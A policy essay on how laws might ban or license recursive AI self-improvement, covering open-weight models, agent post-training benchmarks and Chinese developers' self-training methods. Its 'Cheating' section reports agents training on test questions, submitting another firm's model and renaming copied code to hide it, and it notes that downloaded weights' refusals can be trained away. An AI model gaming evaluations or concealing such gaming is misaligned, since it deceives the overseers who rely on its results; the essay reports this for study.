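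Changing the legal link can alter these results more than changing the type of rule. If the activity-based law covered American citizens everywhere, two American members of the team could no longer avoid it by flying to the fourth country and running the loop there. A link based on the chips' origin would give American authorities some power over the suppliers for the loop in Malaysia, whatever the law said about who may train what.

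### Fewer people or fewer records

The case for developer-based rules is mainly practical. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American firms at the frontier at five to ten, few enough for a regulator to get to know each one. Khanna's planned bill would place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory, reporting directly to a new agency, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. The companies also have offices, bank accounts and customers to lose. A company might split its research among several legal entities so that none spends $1 billion, but Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for firms under common control, and that such splits would be obvious in so small an industry.

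They take another objection more seriously. If dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a rule for the largest companies would miss many of the people who had those capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer, but think the largest developers would still need special rules because the most advanced models would still pose risks of their own.

Activity-based rules also have gaps. Using a grid of firms and activities, the IMF (2014) showed that a rule for one type of firm misses an activity that moves to another type, while a rule for one activity misses firms that switch to a different activity. In AI, a ban on self-improvement loops at large companies could push those loops into start-ups, and a ban on autonomous training could push developers of all sizes towards improving the software around a model instead of its weights.

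The larger weakness is that offences are hard to detect. From outside, a training loop on rented or privately owned chips looks much like other computing, and there is no victim to complain. ControlAI's draft would rely on informants, reports from computing providers that suspect an offence, and inspectors, who could not use their power of entry in private homes. Even inside organisations, bans on using software are hard to enforce. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Using a chatbot at work is easier than running a training loop, so the figure is only a rough guide. Heavy penalties do little if few offenders expect to be caught. For a company with a worldwide turnover below £180 million, the basic maximum fine in ControlAI's draft is £18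 million. If one offender in a hundred has to pay it, the expected cost of offending is £180,000.

Which weakness matters more depends on where the danger comes from. Borio and colleagues recommend activity-based rules when an activity can cause a crisis by itself and regulators can control it in isolation, and entity-based rules when the crisis would come from a firm's combination of activities. A training loop could fit either description. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company whose untrustworthy model helps to train new models and also monitors the company's cybersecurity. The danger there comes from the combination, which exists mainly in large companies. But if a loop could become dangerous on a modest cluster with a downloaded model, regulating ten firms would leave out much of the problem. The choice between the two designs therefore depends partly on an unsettled technical question,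 which is whether the third premise holds on its strict reading.

### Defining the forbidden act

An activity-based rule needs a definition that a court can apply to people who have never heard of recursive self-improvement. Reports of Khanna's plan differ on a word that changes its scope. Common Dreams describes the plan's target as AI that can improve itself *and* modify its objectives without human input, while the summary that Stan reported uses "or". With "and", a loop that made better models but didn't change their objectives would be legal. The word "itself" is also a problem, because a model that trains a separate successor has arguably not improved itself.

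A more careful attempt might read:

> No person may, without a licence, operate a process in which an AI system chooses how to train an AI model, trains it, decides whether to keep the result, and then starts the next round of these steps before a natural person has approved it.

This covers the three-country team's agent, which works through many rounds between its owners' occasional visits. It also covers much ordinary machine learning. Engineers have long used programs that try different training settings overnight and keep the best model. Whether such a program is an "AI system" depends on another definition. ControlAI's draft uses the term for any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. That might include the software a hospital uses to tune a small model that reads X-rays. A bank's fraud filter that retrains itself every night and tests each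 new version against the last could also fall under the ban.

The same definition would miss some of the conduct it is meant to cover. An engineer could approve each new round with a click, without reading anything. The agent could write the training script and ask a person to start it, so that a human "carries out" the training. It could also improve the tools and instructions around the model without changing the weights, or discover a better training method that people then use. Each of these might speed up AI development as much as the forbidden loop.

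ControlAI's draft addresses some of this by treating a system as autonomous if it materially influences the research and no person specified or approved the objectives, designs or methods before each material stage. This is better than requiring approval of every step, which would stop even routine training, since software adjusts a model's weights many thousands of times in one run. The draft's definition of dangerous skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its clause on automated research lacks these words, so a careless approval might be enough to keep a system from counting as autonomous. Adding the words would be easy, though a jury would still have to decide whether an engineer who approved forty plans in one morning had considered any of them.

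The draft is also very broad. Its list of automated research includes generating training data and designing specialised chips, and it sets no minimum size for the models involved. An individual who intentionally broke this part of the law could go to prison for life. A prosecutor would presumably not pursue the hospital, but researchers would have to rely on the prosecutor's judgment.

Another approach is to define the act by its consequences. In June 2026 Representative Latta of Ohio proposed an antitrust exemption for companies that cooperate to reduce AI risks, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Its list of risks includes autonomous improvement, but only if this creates a reasonable risk of helping to build certain weapons, disrupting critical infrastructure or weakening human control over the system. That wording would not cover the fraud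 filter. It suits an exemption, which companies invoke for themselves, but in a criminal law the prosecutor would have to prove what an unfinished model might later do. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law which applies only to models with dangerous properties also gives developers a reason not to look for those properties.

### Combining the two

Limiting the sample definition to general-purpose models above a certain level of computing power or capability would remove most of its excess. This would bring back the difficulty of measuring either, but a flawed threshold does less harm as one condition among several than as the whole test. The resulting law could have two parts. A narrow criminal ban would apply to everyone, including the two team members based in America. The largest developers would also need licences, keep logs of what their agents decided and admit auditors. Borio and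 colleagues recommend a similar combination of rules in finance.

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe another hybrid, in which training one large model brings the whole company under regulation. Any developer that had trained a model with 10^26 operations, or spent $100 million on the computing power for one, would have to follow rules covering all its risky activities. They think this could be a sensible intermediate step, although it keeps some of the drawbacks of counting operations. It has a particular advantage for regulating self-improvement, because a company could not escape the rules by making its next model smaller.

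A hybrid rule's coverage depends on whether it joins its conditions with "and" or "or". A rule for large companies that also run loops is easier to enforce but misses everything that either condition alone would miss. Borio and colleagues give the example of limits on mortgage size, which are rules about lending but in practice may apply only to banks, leaving room for other lenders to take over the business. Joining the conditions with "or" closes that gap and covers far more people.

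One objection to the wider version is that it would use scarce expertise on small cases. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulators have few technical staff and should concentrate on the frontier. They also fear that strict limits on who may use or possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt the limits would work for long without intensive cooperation between states. A ban on a specific kind of training is less intrusive than a ban on possession, but enforcing it against individuals would still require someone to look at what they do with their computers.

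Different jurisdictions might also draw the line in different places. LawAI notes in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* that the American government, the European Union and the leading laboratories already use terms for the most advanced models that differ in meaning. A company could then need a licence for a self-improvement loop in one jurisdiction but not in another, which would give it a reason to move the work.

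In a related argument, Gomes expects restrictions on open-weight models to push activity out of partly auditable settings into places with minimal oversight. His evidence concerns access to models and chips, so it does not show that researchers would move abroad to run training loops. If they did, a hybrid law would cover them only where it had a legal link to them. It could bind an American parent company through its foreign subsidiary, but it would still not restrict the Chinese company in Malaysia.

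## What a published model lets its holder do

How much the gaps in a national rule matter depends on what people outside its reach can do with downloaded weights. The third premise of the gap argument is that they could use the weights for significant AI self-improvement, and researchers have begun to publish experiments relevant to that premise.

### Why a release is permanent

A developer cannot recall a published model, because every copy is complete and runs without contacting the developer. Websites can automatically recognise exact copies of a file, but even a little further training changes the model's weights, so the file no longer matches.

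A company that hosts a commercial model can check accounts, filter requests and answers, keep logs and cut off customers who break its terms. These safeguards are outside the weights, so they don't come with a download. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests. Those refusals do come with the download, but they are stored in the weights, so further training can weaken them. The same would be true of safeguards against self-improvement. A company could make its hosted model decline to start training runs that no person has approved, or could keep the model from being used for research for 90 days, but someone who holds the weights can ignore both restrictions.

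After a model is published, the remaining controls are on hardware, hosting and future releases. A model is useless without hardware, and fewer people have enough of it as models grow. Hosting companies can refuse to store or run a model, which deters casual users more than determined ones. The developer, or perhaps one day the Chinese government, decides whether to publish the next version. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, the models people already hold would fall further behind every month, unless the holders could improve them substantially on their own.

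Adapted versions make a model even harder to withdraw. The Japanese company Rakuten built its Rakuten AI 3.0 on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's Sea-Lion project, which makes models for South-East Asian languages, has built on Alibaba's Qwen. These versions would keep working if DeepSeek and Alibaba withdrew the originals. A government that banned the originals would have to decide whether the ban also covered a Japanese model built on one of them. Neither project is evidence about self-improvement, since adapting a foreign model to local needs is the ordinary commercial use of open weights.

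### The hardware that Kimi K3 needs

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, written shortly before, predicted that it would be the largest known open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion weights against 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's largest, and placed it just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many tests. The model uses only 104 billion of its weights for each fragment of text, according to Moonshot AI's documentation, *Kimi K3*. This saves a great deal of calculation but not much memory, because different fragments need different weights and all of them have to be ready.

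K3's compressed weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. They fit on eight Nvidia B300 chips, which a single server can hold, or on 16 of the older B200 chips. Northflank, a cloud company that sells hosting for such models, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for production use, which means serving many customers at once, and has published no minimum. A team of five doesn't need that capacity, and one rented server might be enough for them to use K3 as an agent.

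Training K3 itself would take much more memory. By a common rule of thumb, conventional training needs about 16 bytes for each weight, to store the weight, the latest correction to it and running averages of past corrections. For 2.8 trillion weights, that is about 45 terabytes, or the memory of more than 150 B300 chips, not counting working space. Other methods freeze the original weights and train a small number of extra ones. They need far less memory but generally work better for limited adjustments than for thorough retraining. The three-country team would therefore find it easiest to have a large model act as the agent and train a small one, as in the best-known experiments.

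### Agents that train small models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small pretrained model, a test to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, but no starter code or training data. The four models had between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and the seven tests covered mathematics, programming, science, the use of software tools, creative writing and medical advice. Agents could choose any method, but could not train on the test questions, tamper with the scoring or hand in a different model.

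The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' weighted average score from 7.5 to 23.2 per cent. The versions post-trained by the models' developers scored 51.1 per cent. Much of the agents' gain was easy to get, because the untrained models often failed by answering in the wrong format. Showing them a few worked examples, without any training, brought them to 18.1 per cent. Rank and colleagues therefore expect agents to reach about 30 per cent fairly easily, but think approaching 50 will be much harder.

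Agents did better on some narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 per cent on the tool-use test, where Google's own version scored 67. But Google had built a general assistant, while the agent worked only on this skill. Money was a minor obstacle, since the chip cost at most about $30 per run and the charges for using the agent were often small too.

Downloadable agents matter most to the argument that national rules have gaps, because a company can cut off a team that rents Claude or GPT. These agents did badly in March 2026. GLM-5 reached 13.9 per cent and Kimi K2.5 reached 10.3 per cent, while GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking did not improve the small models.

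By November, open-weight models had almost caught up with closed ones. *TrainExplorer* (2026), by researchers at Alibaba and several Chinese universities and institutes, reports scores on the same benchmark of 31.96 for Kimi K3 and 31.70 for GLM-5.2, compared with 32.90 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 36.23 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers ran GLM-5.2 inside their own software, it scored 39.02.

That software has an agent search a library of more than 300 research papers for training methods that might suit the task. One agent then proposes a change, a second carries it out and a third compares the outcome with an earlier run. Each round changes only one part of the process, so the third agent can identify what caused any difference. In trials on the smallest model, the score fell from 37.77 to 32.51 without the planning stage, and to 34.22 when the agents could change several parts at once.

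The software around a model may therefore matter as much as the model. GLM-4.7, which achieved nothing in March, scored 33.39 in *TrainExplorer*'s results when given a tool for generating training data. Such tools are easy to share once published. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) goes further by describing how to produce large numbers of practice tasks and train an agent on them. This makes skill at post-training part of the agent's weights, so a developer who published the weights would also publish the skill.

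The November scores come from the researchers' own runs, and part of the improvement since March comes from better software, not better weights. Even so, an agent that anyone can download now does this work about as well as most of the closed models in the comparison.

### Cheating

Many agents broke the rules of the benchmark. Rank and colleagues had an AI model inspect the code from each run, and it flagged 23 cases in which five agents had trained on test material. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of these cases, in 84 runs. MiniMax M2.5 trained a model on all 448 questions of the science test, repeated ten times. Kimi K2.5, after several failed attempts, submitted a version of the model that Alibaba had already post-trained. In one case, Opus 4.6 renamed the functions in copied programming problems, which made the copying harder to spot.

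Flagged runs received the untrained model's score, so the cheating that the inspector caught did not inflate the averages, but the inspector may have missed some. In an unattended loop, the same behaviour would be a practical problem as well as a safety one. An agent that keeps the highest-scoring version may keep one that has memorised the answers, and the next round then starts from a model no better than the last.

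### A larger experiment

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) at Amazon used AI agents to test changes to the training of a downloadable model with 30 billion weights. The model came from Nvidia, which had set up a public competition in solving logic puzzles. The work took several weeks on clusters of H200 chips. In each of four rounds, eight agents started from the same training set-up, which people had built and checked. Seven tried different changes and one ran the set-up unchanged for comparison. Another agent then read the results and rewrote the instructions for the next round.

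The score on the competition's public leaderboard rose from 0.80 to 0.86, which ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries at the start of June 2026. The best human entry scored 0.87. This is a modest gain on one kind of puzzle, but people did none of the work between building the set-up and submitting the final model.

The third round shows how such a loop can go wrong. The agents raised their internal test score from 0.84 to 0.93, but the leaderboard score rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. The instructions for the fourth round therefore told them to distrust the internal score and look for changes that might even lower it, and the leaderboard score rose again. Shi and colleagues consider this reversal more important than the final ranking, because the system revised its own standard of success. It could do so only because it fetched an outside score from the leaderboard after every round. Because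 the leaderboard also guided the search, the final 0.86 is not a fully independent test.

Shi and colleagues ran their campaign only once and do not identify the model behind the agents, so the result does not show that a downloadable agent could have done the same. They also ran the system on models with 120 and 550 billion weights, but claim only that the process finished.

Both experiments fit the definition of an autonomous training loop, and a broad activity-based ban would have covered a university group with one rented chip. The experiments leave little doubt that the third premise holds on its loose reading. The strict reading requires a successor that comes near the best existing models or can keep improving itself, and neither experiment produced one. GLM-5.2 trained models with at most 4 billion weights, which could not have replaced it as the trainer. Amazon's agents trained a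 puzzle-solver that did not become the agent for the next round.

It is also unclear whether more time would help. In the March experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 made little progress after about five hours, and when Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped before the tenth hour. This plateau may not last, since these were older agents and the top score on the benchmark has since risen from 23 to 39 per cent.

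### How far behind published models are

As long as holders cannot improve a model much beyond what its developer released, the best published model roughly sets the level of capability available to them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of capability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months.

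The lag is longer on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks, measured in October 2026 with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The UK AI Security Institute has put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

A lag of this kind is the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June, using the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 had matched the score GPT-5.4 reached 3.4 months earlier, but it scored 51 when the best closed model had 60. Catching up with the current leader can take longer than the lag suggests. Epoch's average gap was 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which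 OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance, and argues that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the outside companies that host Chinese models for this testing may run them badly.

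None of these indices measures skill at AI research. The post-training benchmark comes closest, and the lag on it looks short. Kimi K3, launched in July, outscored Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which both came out in April. But the comparison leaves out Claude Fable 5, and the benchmark's small models and short runs may hide differences that would show up in harder research.

### How soon a follower could draw level

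The lag also limits what one country can gain by slowing its own companies. Suppose the leading American developer normally finishes a new model every four months, and a law like Amodei's makes it wait 60 to 90 days after each one. If it makes no progress during the wait, its cycle grows to six or seven months and it advances at 57 to 67 per cent of its old pace. If a Chinese developer four months behind faced no such law and kept moving at the leader's old pace, it would catch up in about 9 to 12 months.

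With a normal cycle of *c* months, an added wait of *w* and a lag of *L*, the time needed is *L*(*c* + *w*)/*w*. Each of the other rows in the table changes one assumption from the first row. The last column shows how much the law has delayed the frontier by then.

| Assumption | Months to draw level, 90-day wait | Months to draw level, 60-day wait | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-month lag, follower advances on its own | 9 | 12 | 4 months |
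| Seven-month lag | 16 | 21 | 7 months |
| Half of the follower's progress comes from the leader | 19 | 24 | 8 months |
| The leader loses only half of the wait | 15 | 20 | 4 months |

The third row assumes that half of the follower's progress depends on copying or learning from the leader, and therefore slows when the leader does. That would fit ChinaTalk's rough estimate that Chinese developers would trail by about twice as many months without such help.

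The wait would probably set the company back by less than its full length, as in the fourth row, although nobody has yet measured the delay. Engineers could keep working with older models, and the company could still collect data and build data centres. If computing power limits the company's progress, getting a new assistant two months late may make little difference. The delay would be larger if most of the company's speed came from its newest model. Anthropic's present wait is 14 days, and even if it lost all of that time, the follower would need more than three years to catch up.

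The calculation also assumes smooth progress, although the leader would release only one or two models in the 9 to 12 months of the first row. It assumes that every new model triggers the wait. It also assumes that the follower can match the leader's old pace with far fewer chips, which favours the follower. The follower is a developer with its own clusters and research staff, such as MiniMax, which says in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) that its M2.7 model handles 30 to 50 per cent of the daily work of improving its models. The three-country team would benefit only once such a developer published its weights.

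If the follower advances on its own, the delay in the last column equals the lag, however long the wait is. In the first row with a 60-day wait, the leader makes eight months' worth of progress in 12 months, and the follower reaches the same point at the same time. From then on the follower is ahead, and it reaches each new point four months later than the leader would have without the law. A longer wait would only let the follower catch up sooner. To gain the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, the United States would need a longer lead, a follower that depends heavily on American advances, or one that also agreed to slow down.

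## Self-training in Chinese developers' published methods

How fast a Chinese developer could catch up with slower American companies depends partly on how much it can learn from its own models. Chinese companies publish a good deal about this. Their technical reports describe models that write training material, mark answers and teach other models, and MiniMax describes an agent that runs experiments for its researchers. Outsiders can test a published model, but they can rarely check its developer's claims about how it was made.

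Nearly all of this is successor training, since an earlier model does part of the work. Whether a method is also an autonomous training loop depends on who chooses the data, who sets the reward (the standard for judging one answer better than another), who starts the training run, and who approves the successor.

### Models that write training material

Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion fragments of text. According to the Qwen3 technical report, earlier Qwen models generated trillions of those fragments, in the form of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code.

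For Kimi K2, released the same year, Moonshot had a model rewrite existing passages in different styles while keeping the facts, because repeated training on the same words teaches a model less each time. In a small trial, a model trained ten times on the original text answered 23.8 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 28.9 per cent for a model trained once on each of ten different rewrites.

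Moonshot also needed examples of a model using software tools. It collected more than 3,000 real tools and invented over 20,000 more. Models then simulated the users and the tools' responses, and attempted the tasks. Another model checked each attempt against a list of criteria, and Moonshot kept only the successful attempts as training data.

DeepSeek used a simpler filter for R1, the reasoning model it published in January 2025. An early version of R1 wrote several answers to each problem, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones, about 600,000 worked solutions in total. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and factual questions, then went back to the pretrained model R1 was built from and trained it on the whole set.

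In each case, people chose the topics, sources and filters, but they cannot have read much of the result. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 25,000 years to read a trillion word fragments. If a law required human approval of generated data, people could therefore approve only the method that generates it.

### Rewards that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. An ordinary program can score the attempt if a mathematics problem has a known answer or a programming exercise comes with tests.

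DeepSeek tried this on a pretrained model without first showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on a 2024 American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. DeepSeek avoided using a trained model to score answers to these problems, because the model in training might have learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

The method has a model write a group of answers to one problem and compares their rewards. Training then adjusts the model according to each answer's advantage, *A* = (*r* − *m*)/*s*, where *r* is the answer's reward, *m* is the group's average reward and *s* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of 16 answers are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all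 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

Developers therefore need problems that their model solves some of the time, but they do not necessarily need many. Alibaba used only 3,995 problems for this stage of Qwen3. Over 170 training steps, its largest model's score on the same mathematics competition rose from 70.1 to 85.1 per cent. The model supplied the attempts, while people chose the problems and the checking rules.

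### Models that mark answers

Essays and advice can't be checked against an answer key, so developers used to pay people to compare answers and then trained a separate model to predict those people's preferences as a single number. For Kimi K2, Moonshot partly replaced this method by having the model judge its own answers against written criteria. Moonshot kept the judge accurate by also training it on tasks with checkable results.

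*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek no longer uses separate models to predict a numerical score for each answer. The company prepares tasks with written marking criteria, and the model that writes the answers also marks them. Training improves both skills together. DeepSeek claims that this gives "highly robust scoring" with very few human annotations, but gives no measurement alongside the claim.

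A model that misses a certain kind of error when writing may also miss it when marking, and training would then reward the error. The written criteria limit this risk, since people still decide what a good answer should contain. But the model decides whether a particular answer meets them, so it has more control over the reward than when a program checks the answer.

### Teachers and students in one family

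A company can also use its own large model to teach a smaller one, a process called distillation. The smaller model can copy the larger model's answers, or it can write its own and have the larger model correct them fragment by fragment. Alibaba compared the second method with reinforcement learning on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, starting both from a version that scored 55.0 per cent on the mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 chip-hours, while correction by the larger model raised it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800.

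DeepSeek found something similar with the simpler method. A 32-billion-weight model trained on R1's 800,000 examples scored 72.6 per cent on that competition, compared with 47.0 per cent for a model of the same size trained only by reinforcement learning. A company with one strong model can therefore make good smaller ones with little computing power.

DeepSeek V4 applies the same idea to models of equal standing. DeepSeek first trained specialist models in fields such as mathematics, programming and following instructions, using selected examples and then reinforcement learning. It then used more than ten of these specialists to train a single student model, which became the finished model. This replaced the stage in which DeepSeek's previous model had learned several skills at once through reinforcement learning.

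The student writes an answer, and training brings its probabilities for each next fragment closer to the specialist's. The difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all possible fragments, where *p* is the student's probability and *q* the specialist's. If the student gives two candidates probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.31. It is zero when the two agree. DeepSeek computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 fragments, because estimates based only on the fragment the student wrote made training unstable.

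The company reports that this set-up substantially speeds up its model release cycle. It estimated that the finished V4-Pro was about three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning tests.

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, combined specialists in a similar way for GLM-4.5 in 2025. It also used a small cycle to train agents. When reinforcement learning stopped producing gains, Zhipu retrained the starting model on the improved model's answers, then resumed reinforcement learning from the retrained model. Of the ordinary methods, this comes nearest to recursive self-improvement, because each model helps to make the next. But Zhipu's engineers designed the cycle, and Zhipu's report describes no agent that decided when to repeat it.

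American developers use these techniques too. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) calls generated data and models acting as judges "standard building blocks for frontier models". *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the American company Thinking Machines Lab publishes official examples of distillation from several teacher models.

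A developer usually needs a teacher model's weights to train a student model on the teacher's output probabilities. Customers of a closed model mostly see only finished text, but that is enough for the simpler method of training the student on the text itself, which is how developers normally learn from a competitor's model.

### MiniMax's research agent

In the methods above, models supply material and judgments while people run the process. MiniMax claims to have let models run part of the process too. It released M2.7 on 18 March 2026 (CnTechPost, *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities*, 2026), calling it the company's first model to participate deeply in its own evolution.

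An internal version of M2.7 built what MiniMax calls a research harness, software that gives a model tools, memory and working instructions. In MiniMax's account, a researcher on its reinforcement learning team discusses an idea for an experiment with the harness's agent. The agent searches the literature, prepares the data and launches the experiment. It then monitors the results, reads the logs, finds faults and repairs the code. Researchers step in only for "critical decisions and discussions".

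MiniMax credits M2.7 with 30 to 50 per cent of this workflow but does not say whether that means hours, steps or something else. If it means working time, and the rest of the work takes as long as before, the team would finish between 1.4 and 2 times as fast. The gain would be smaller wherever researchers spend their time waiting for a training run to end. The figure describes one team's routine, not how much of M2.7 the model built itself.

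In a second exercise, MiniMax had M2.7 work on improving a model's programming performance for more than 100 rounds without human intervention. In each round, M2.7 analysed failures, planned a change, edited the software around the model, ran tests and decided whether to keep the change. It found better settings for how the model picks its words, wrote more specific working instructions and added a check for agents stuck in a loop. MiniMax reports a 30 per cent improvement on its internal tests.

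The changes MiniMax lists are all to settings, instructions and code, and it does not report that the 100 rounds altered any weights. It also does not specify whether the gain was 30 points or 30 per cent of the earlier score, or give a result on tests that the agent had not used to choose its changes. As with Amazon's agents, some of the internal gain may have disappeared on new tasks.

M2.7's results in the third exercise are easier to compare with those of other models. It entered 22 machine learning competitions from a collection that OpenAI published. It had three 24-hour trials and worked without people, criticising its own results after every round. In the best trial it won 15 medals, nine of them gold. Its average medal rate was 66.6 per cent, the same as Gemini 3.1's but below GPT-5.4's 71.2 and Claude Opus 4.6's 75.7. MiniMax ran the trials itself. The competition tasks can run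 on a single modest chip and have clear scores, so they resemble the small-model experiments more than the training of a frontier model.

MiniMax kept M2.7 closed at launch, which VentureBeat took as a sign that Chinese start-ups were moving away from open release. The weights are now on Hugging Face with MiniMax's model card, but people who download them do not automatically get the research harness. The code MiniMax offered with its announcement was for an entertainment demonstration.

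MiniMax expects later systems to coordinate data, training and testing without human involvement. Zhipu similarly says it aims to make its next model "fully self-training", though the phrase does not make clear whether people would still approve the finished product. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* describes a university system that also works on this, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's ASI-Evolve, which repeatedly varies AI models, their training and their data.

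### Five levels of self-improvement

Thirty-five Chinese researchers, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, proposed a scale for this handover in September 2026. Their paper, "The Last AI Built by Humans", has not yet gone through peer review, as Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* points out. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises the five levels:

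1. AI carries out improvements that people designed.
2. AI finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
3. AI decides what the model should learn next.
4. AI also decides how the model adapts after release.
5. AI can redesign the process of improvement itself.

Most of the methods in DeepSeek's and Alibaba's reports would count as Level 1. MiniMax's 100 rounds look like Level 2, since M2.7 diagnosed failures and chose the fixes. Amazon's agents arguably performed a small version of Level 5 when they rewrote the instructions for their own search, although they worked on only one kind of puzzle.

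The researchers classified 491 existing papers and put 75.4 per cent at the first two levels and 5.9 per cent, or about 29 papers, at the fifth. These figures reflect what researchers are attempting and are not evidence that 29 systems can keep improving themselves. The paper describes sustained gains from one model generation to the next as an unsolved problem. It identifies programming as the most promising field because software tests give immediate feedback, whereas experiments in medicine or robotics are slow and expensive.

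Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI generating better and better AIs by itself is "nonsense". He argued that computers have refined their own performance for decades, but that a system cannot improve recursively unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test itself thoroughly in the real world. This is a reasonable objection to extrapolating from four rounds on a puzzle to a machine that builds all its successors. It is weaker against more modest claims, because an agent that never designs a chip can still save a developer a great deal of labour, using hardware that people buy for it.

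Kayla Blomquist of the Oxford China Policy Lab noted that the paper describes a gradual handover and that there may never be an obvious last model built by humans. Any line legislators draw between permitted help and forbidden self-improvement will therefore be partly arbitrary.

The five levels would also be a poor basis for a ban. They measure how much of the improvement process AI controls, and even at Level 5 people may set the objectives, protect the tests and veto a release. The sample ban on unapproved rounds of training could prohibit a Level 2 system that trained one model after another overnight, but it would allow a Level 5 system that waited for a person's approval before each round.

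### American figures

American companies report more help from AI than MiniMax does, though they measure it differently. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, and that the company's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In an internal survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks these figures probably overstate the real gain. Der Spiegel (2026) adds that developers have to check the code line by line because AI too often produces something that does not work.

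Anthropic's 80 per cent is a share of code and MiniMax's 30 to 50 per cent is a share of research, so the figures cannot be used to rank the two companies. In one Anthropic experiment, people chose an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers made modest progress on it in about a week, while agents came close to solving it in more than 800 combined hours of work. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 of "glimpses" of Meta's systems improving themselves but gave no figure, according to The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI*.

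MiniMax's claims seem far below the danger levels set in the American companies' safety policies. One sign of OpenAI's "Critical" level is that progress from one model generation to the next takes a fifth as long as equivalent work did in 2024. OpenAI's policy is to halt development at that level until it has defined suitable safeguards. Anthropic's threshold includes replacing its whole research staff at competitive cost, and Google DeepMind's involves fully automating a team that improves AI capabilities. Even read generously, MiniMax's figure implies only that one team works twice as fast.

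### Which methods a ban would cover

The table answers the four questions for each method, then shows whether the method would fall under the sample ban on repeated training that an AI system directs without human approval of each round. Entries that name engineers are partly an inference, because the developers describe no agent doing the job.

| Method | Who chooses the data | Who sets the reward | Who starts the run | Who approves the successor | Covered by the sample ban |
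|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and filtering examples | Engineers choose topics, models write the text | Engineers set the filters, models apply some of them | Engineers | Engineers | No |
| Reinforcement with automatic checks | Engineers | Engineers | Engineers | Engineers | No |
| Models marking answers | Engineers | Engineers write the criteria, the model gives the marks | Engineers | Engineers | No |
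| Teachers and students | Engineers choose the tasks, a model writes the answers | The teacher models | Engineers | Engineers | No |
| MiniMax's daily research | Researchers, with the agent's help | Researchers | The agent | Researchers | Only if the agent repeats training without approval |
| MiniMax's 100 rounds | Largely the agent | MiniMax's internal tests | The agent, after the first round | The agent, for each change | No, if no weights changed |
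| MiniMax's competition trials | The organisers | The organisers | The agent | The agent | Yes |

The methods in the first four rows are ordinary practice. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* describes models as routinely training on data they generated themselves. A ban broad enough to cover this would stop most companies from making a modern language model. ControlAI's draft is nearly that broad, and companies would have to rely on its exception for methods that people approved beforehand.

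The sample ban would prohibit MiniMax's competition trials, although they produced small models for tasks that nobody considers dangerous. It would allow the 100 rounds because the agent worked on the software around the model, even though they were just as autonomous and improved a product the company cares about. A legislator could extend the ban to that software, but it would then also cover an agent that rewrites its own instructions for booking hotel rooms.

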